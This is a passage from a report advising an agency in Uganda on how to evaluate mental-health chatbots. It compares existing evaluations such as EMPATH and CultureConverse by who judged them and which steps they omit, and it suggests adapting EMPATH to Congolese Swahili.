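The agency can also protect the comparison by running both versions at the same time on the same model. An update would then reach both groups, and the agency could check whether the gap between them changed afterwards. Repeating a fixed set of test conversations every week would help it notice unannounced updates.

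### What recent evaluations leave out

Most recent evaluations cover safety and use simulated users. *EMPATH* is the most relevant because it combines long conversations with a specific culture. One model plays people seeking help, including deported and Indigenous Mexicans, and another scores the chatbot on 19 measures. For example, the chatbot has to suggest Mexican crisis lines rather than American ones. Psychologists helped define the measures, but only one of the 19 assesses cultural sensitivity, and *EMPATH* includes no ratings by community members. Its scores also depend on the scoring method. When Chacón Sartori replaced general 1-to-10 ratings with pass-or-fail criteria, the average score fell from 8.49 to 7.14 and Claude Opus 4.7 overtook GPT-5.5.

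*AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026) likewise compared clinicians' and AI judges' ratings of conversations with simulated users. The developers automated the test so that it could keep up with new models. In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (2026), 27 British and American doctors rated single exchanges, and 270 of the 375 got only one rating. *Large Language Models for Mental Health* (2026) covers six languages but tests whether models detect depression and suicidal thoughts, not how they respond.

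*CultureConverse* (2026) has the best arrangements for community raters, although it concerns everyday assistance in East and Southeast Asia. Its 42 raters came from the regions they judged, and every dialogue received three independent sets of scores. It also reports how often two raters' scores were within one point of each other, a measure the agency could copy.

| Evaluation | Who judged | Steps it omits |
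|---|---|---|
| *EMPATH* | AI models, with a small check by two psychologists | Local accounts, community raters, users' own outcomes, trial |
| *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* | Clinicians and AI models | Community raters, users' own outcomes, trial |
| *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* | Doctors, and an AI model | Human ratings of whole conversations, community raters, users' own outcomes, trial |
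| *SAFE-Teen* | Clinicians and AI models | Community raters, users' own outcomes, trial |
| *CultureConverse* | Raters from each region, and AI models | Clinicians, users' own outcomes, trial |

Developers can run these tests in days, before anyone in distress uses the chatbot, so it is reasonable that the tests don't include a trial. Leaving out community raters is harder to excuse, because raters cost little compared with a trial. The agency in Uganda would also find few African examples to copy. In *AI-Powered Mental Health Chatbots in Africa*, Lebese and Tsibolane (2026) reviewed 52 studies and found that few had adapted their chatbots specifically for Africa.

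It could still reuse *EMPATH*, because Chacón Sartori released the scenarios, simulated users and marking schemes and designed them so that others can add languages. Adding Congolese Swahili would mean replacing the Mexican phrases for despair with phrases from the settlement's interviews, and the Mexican crisis lines with services people there can reach.
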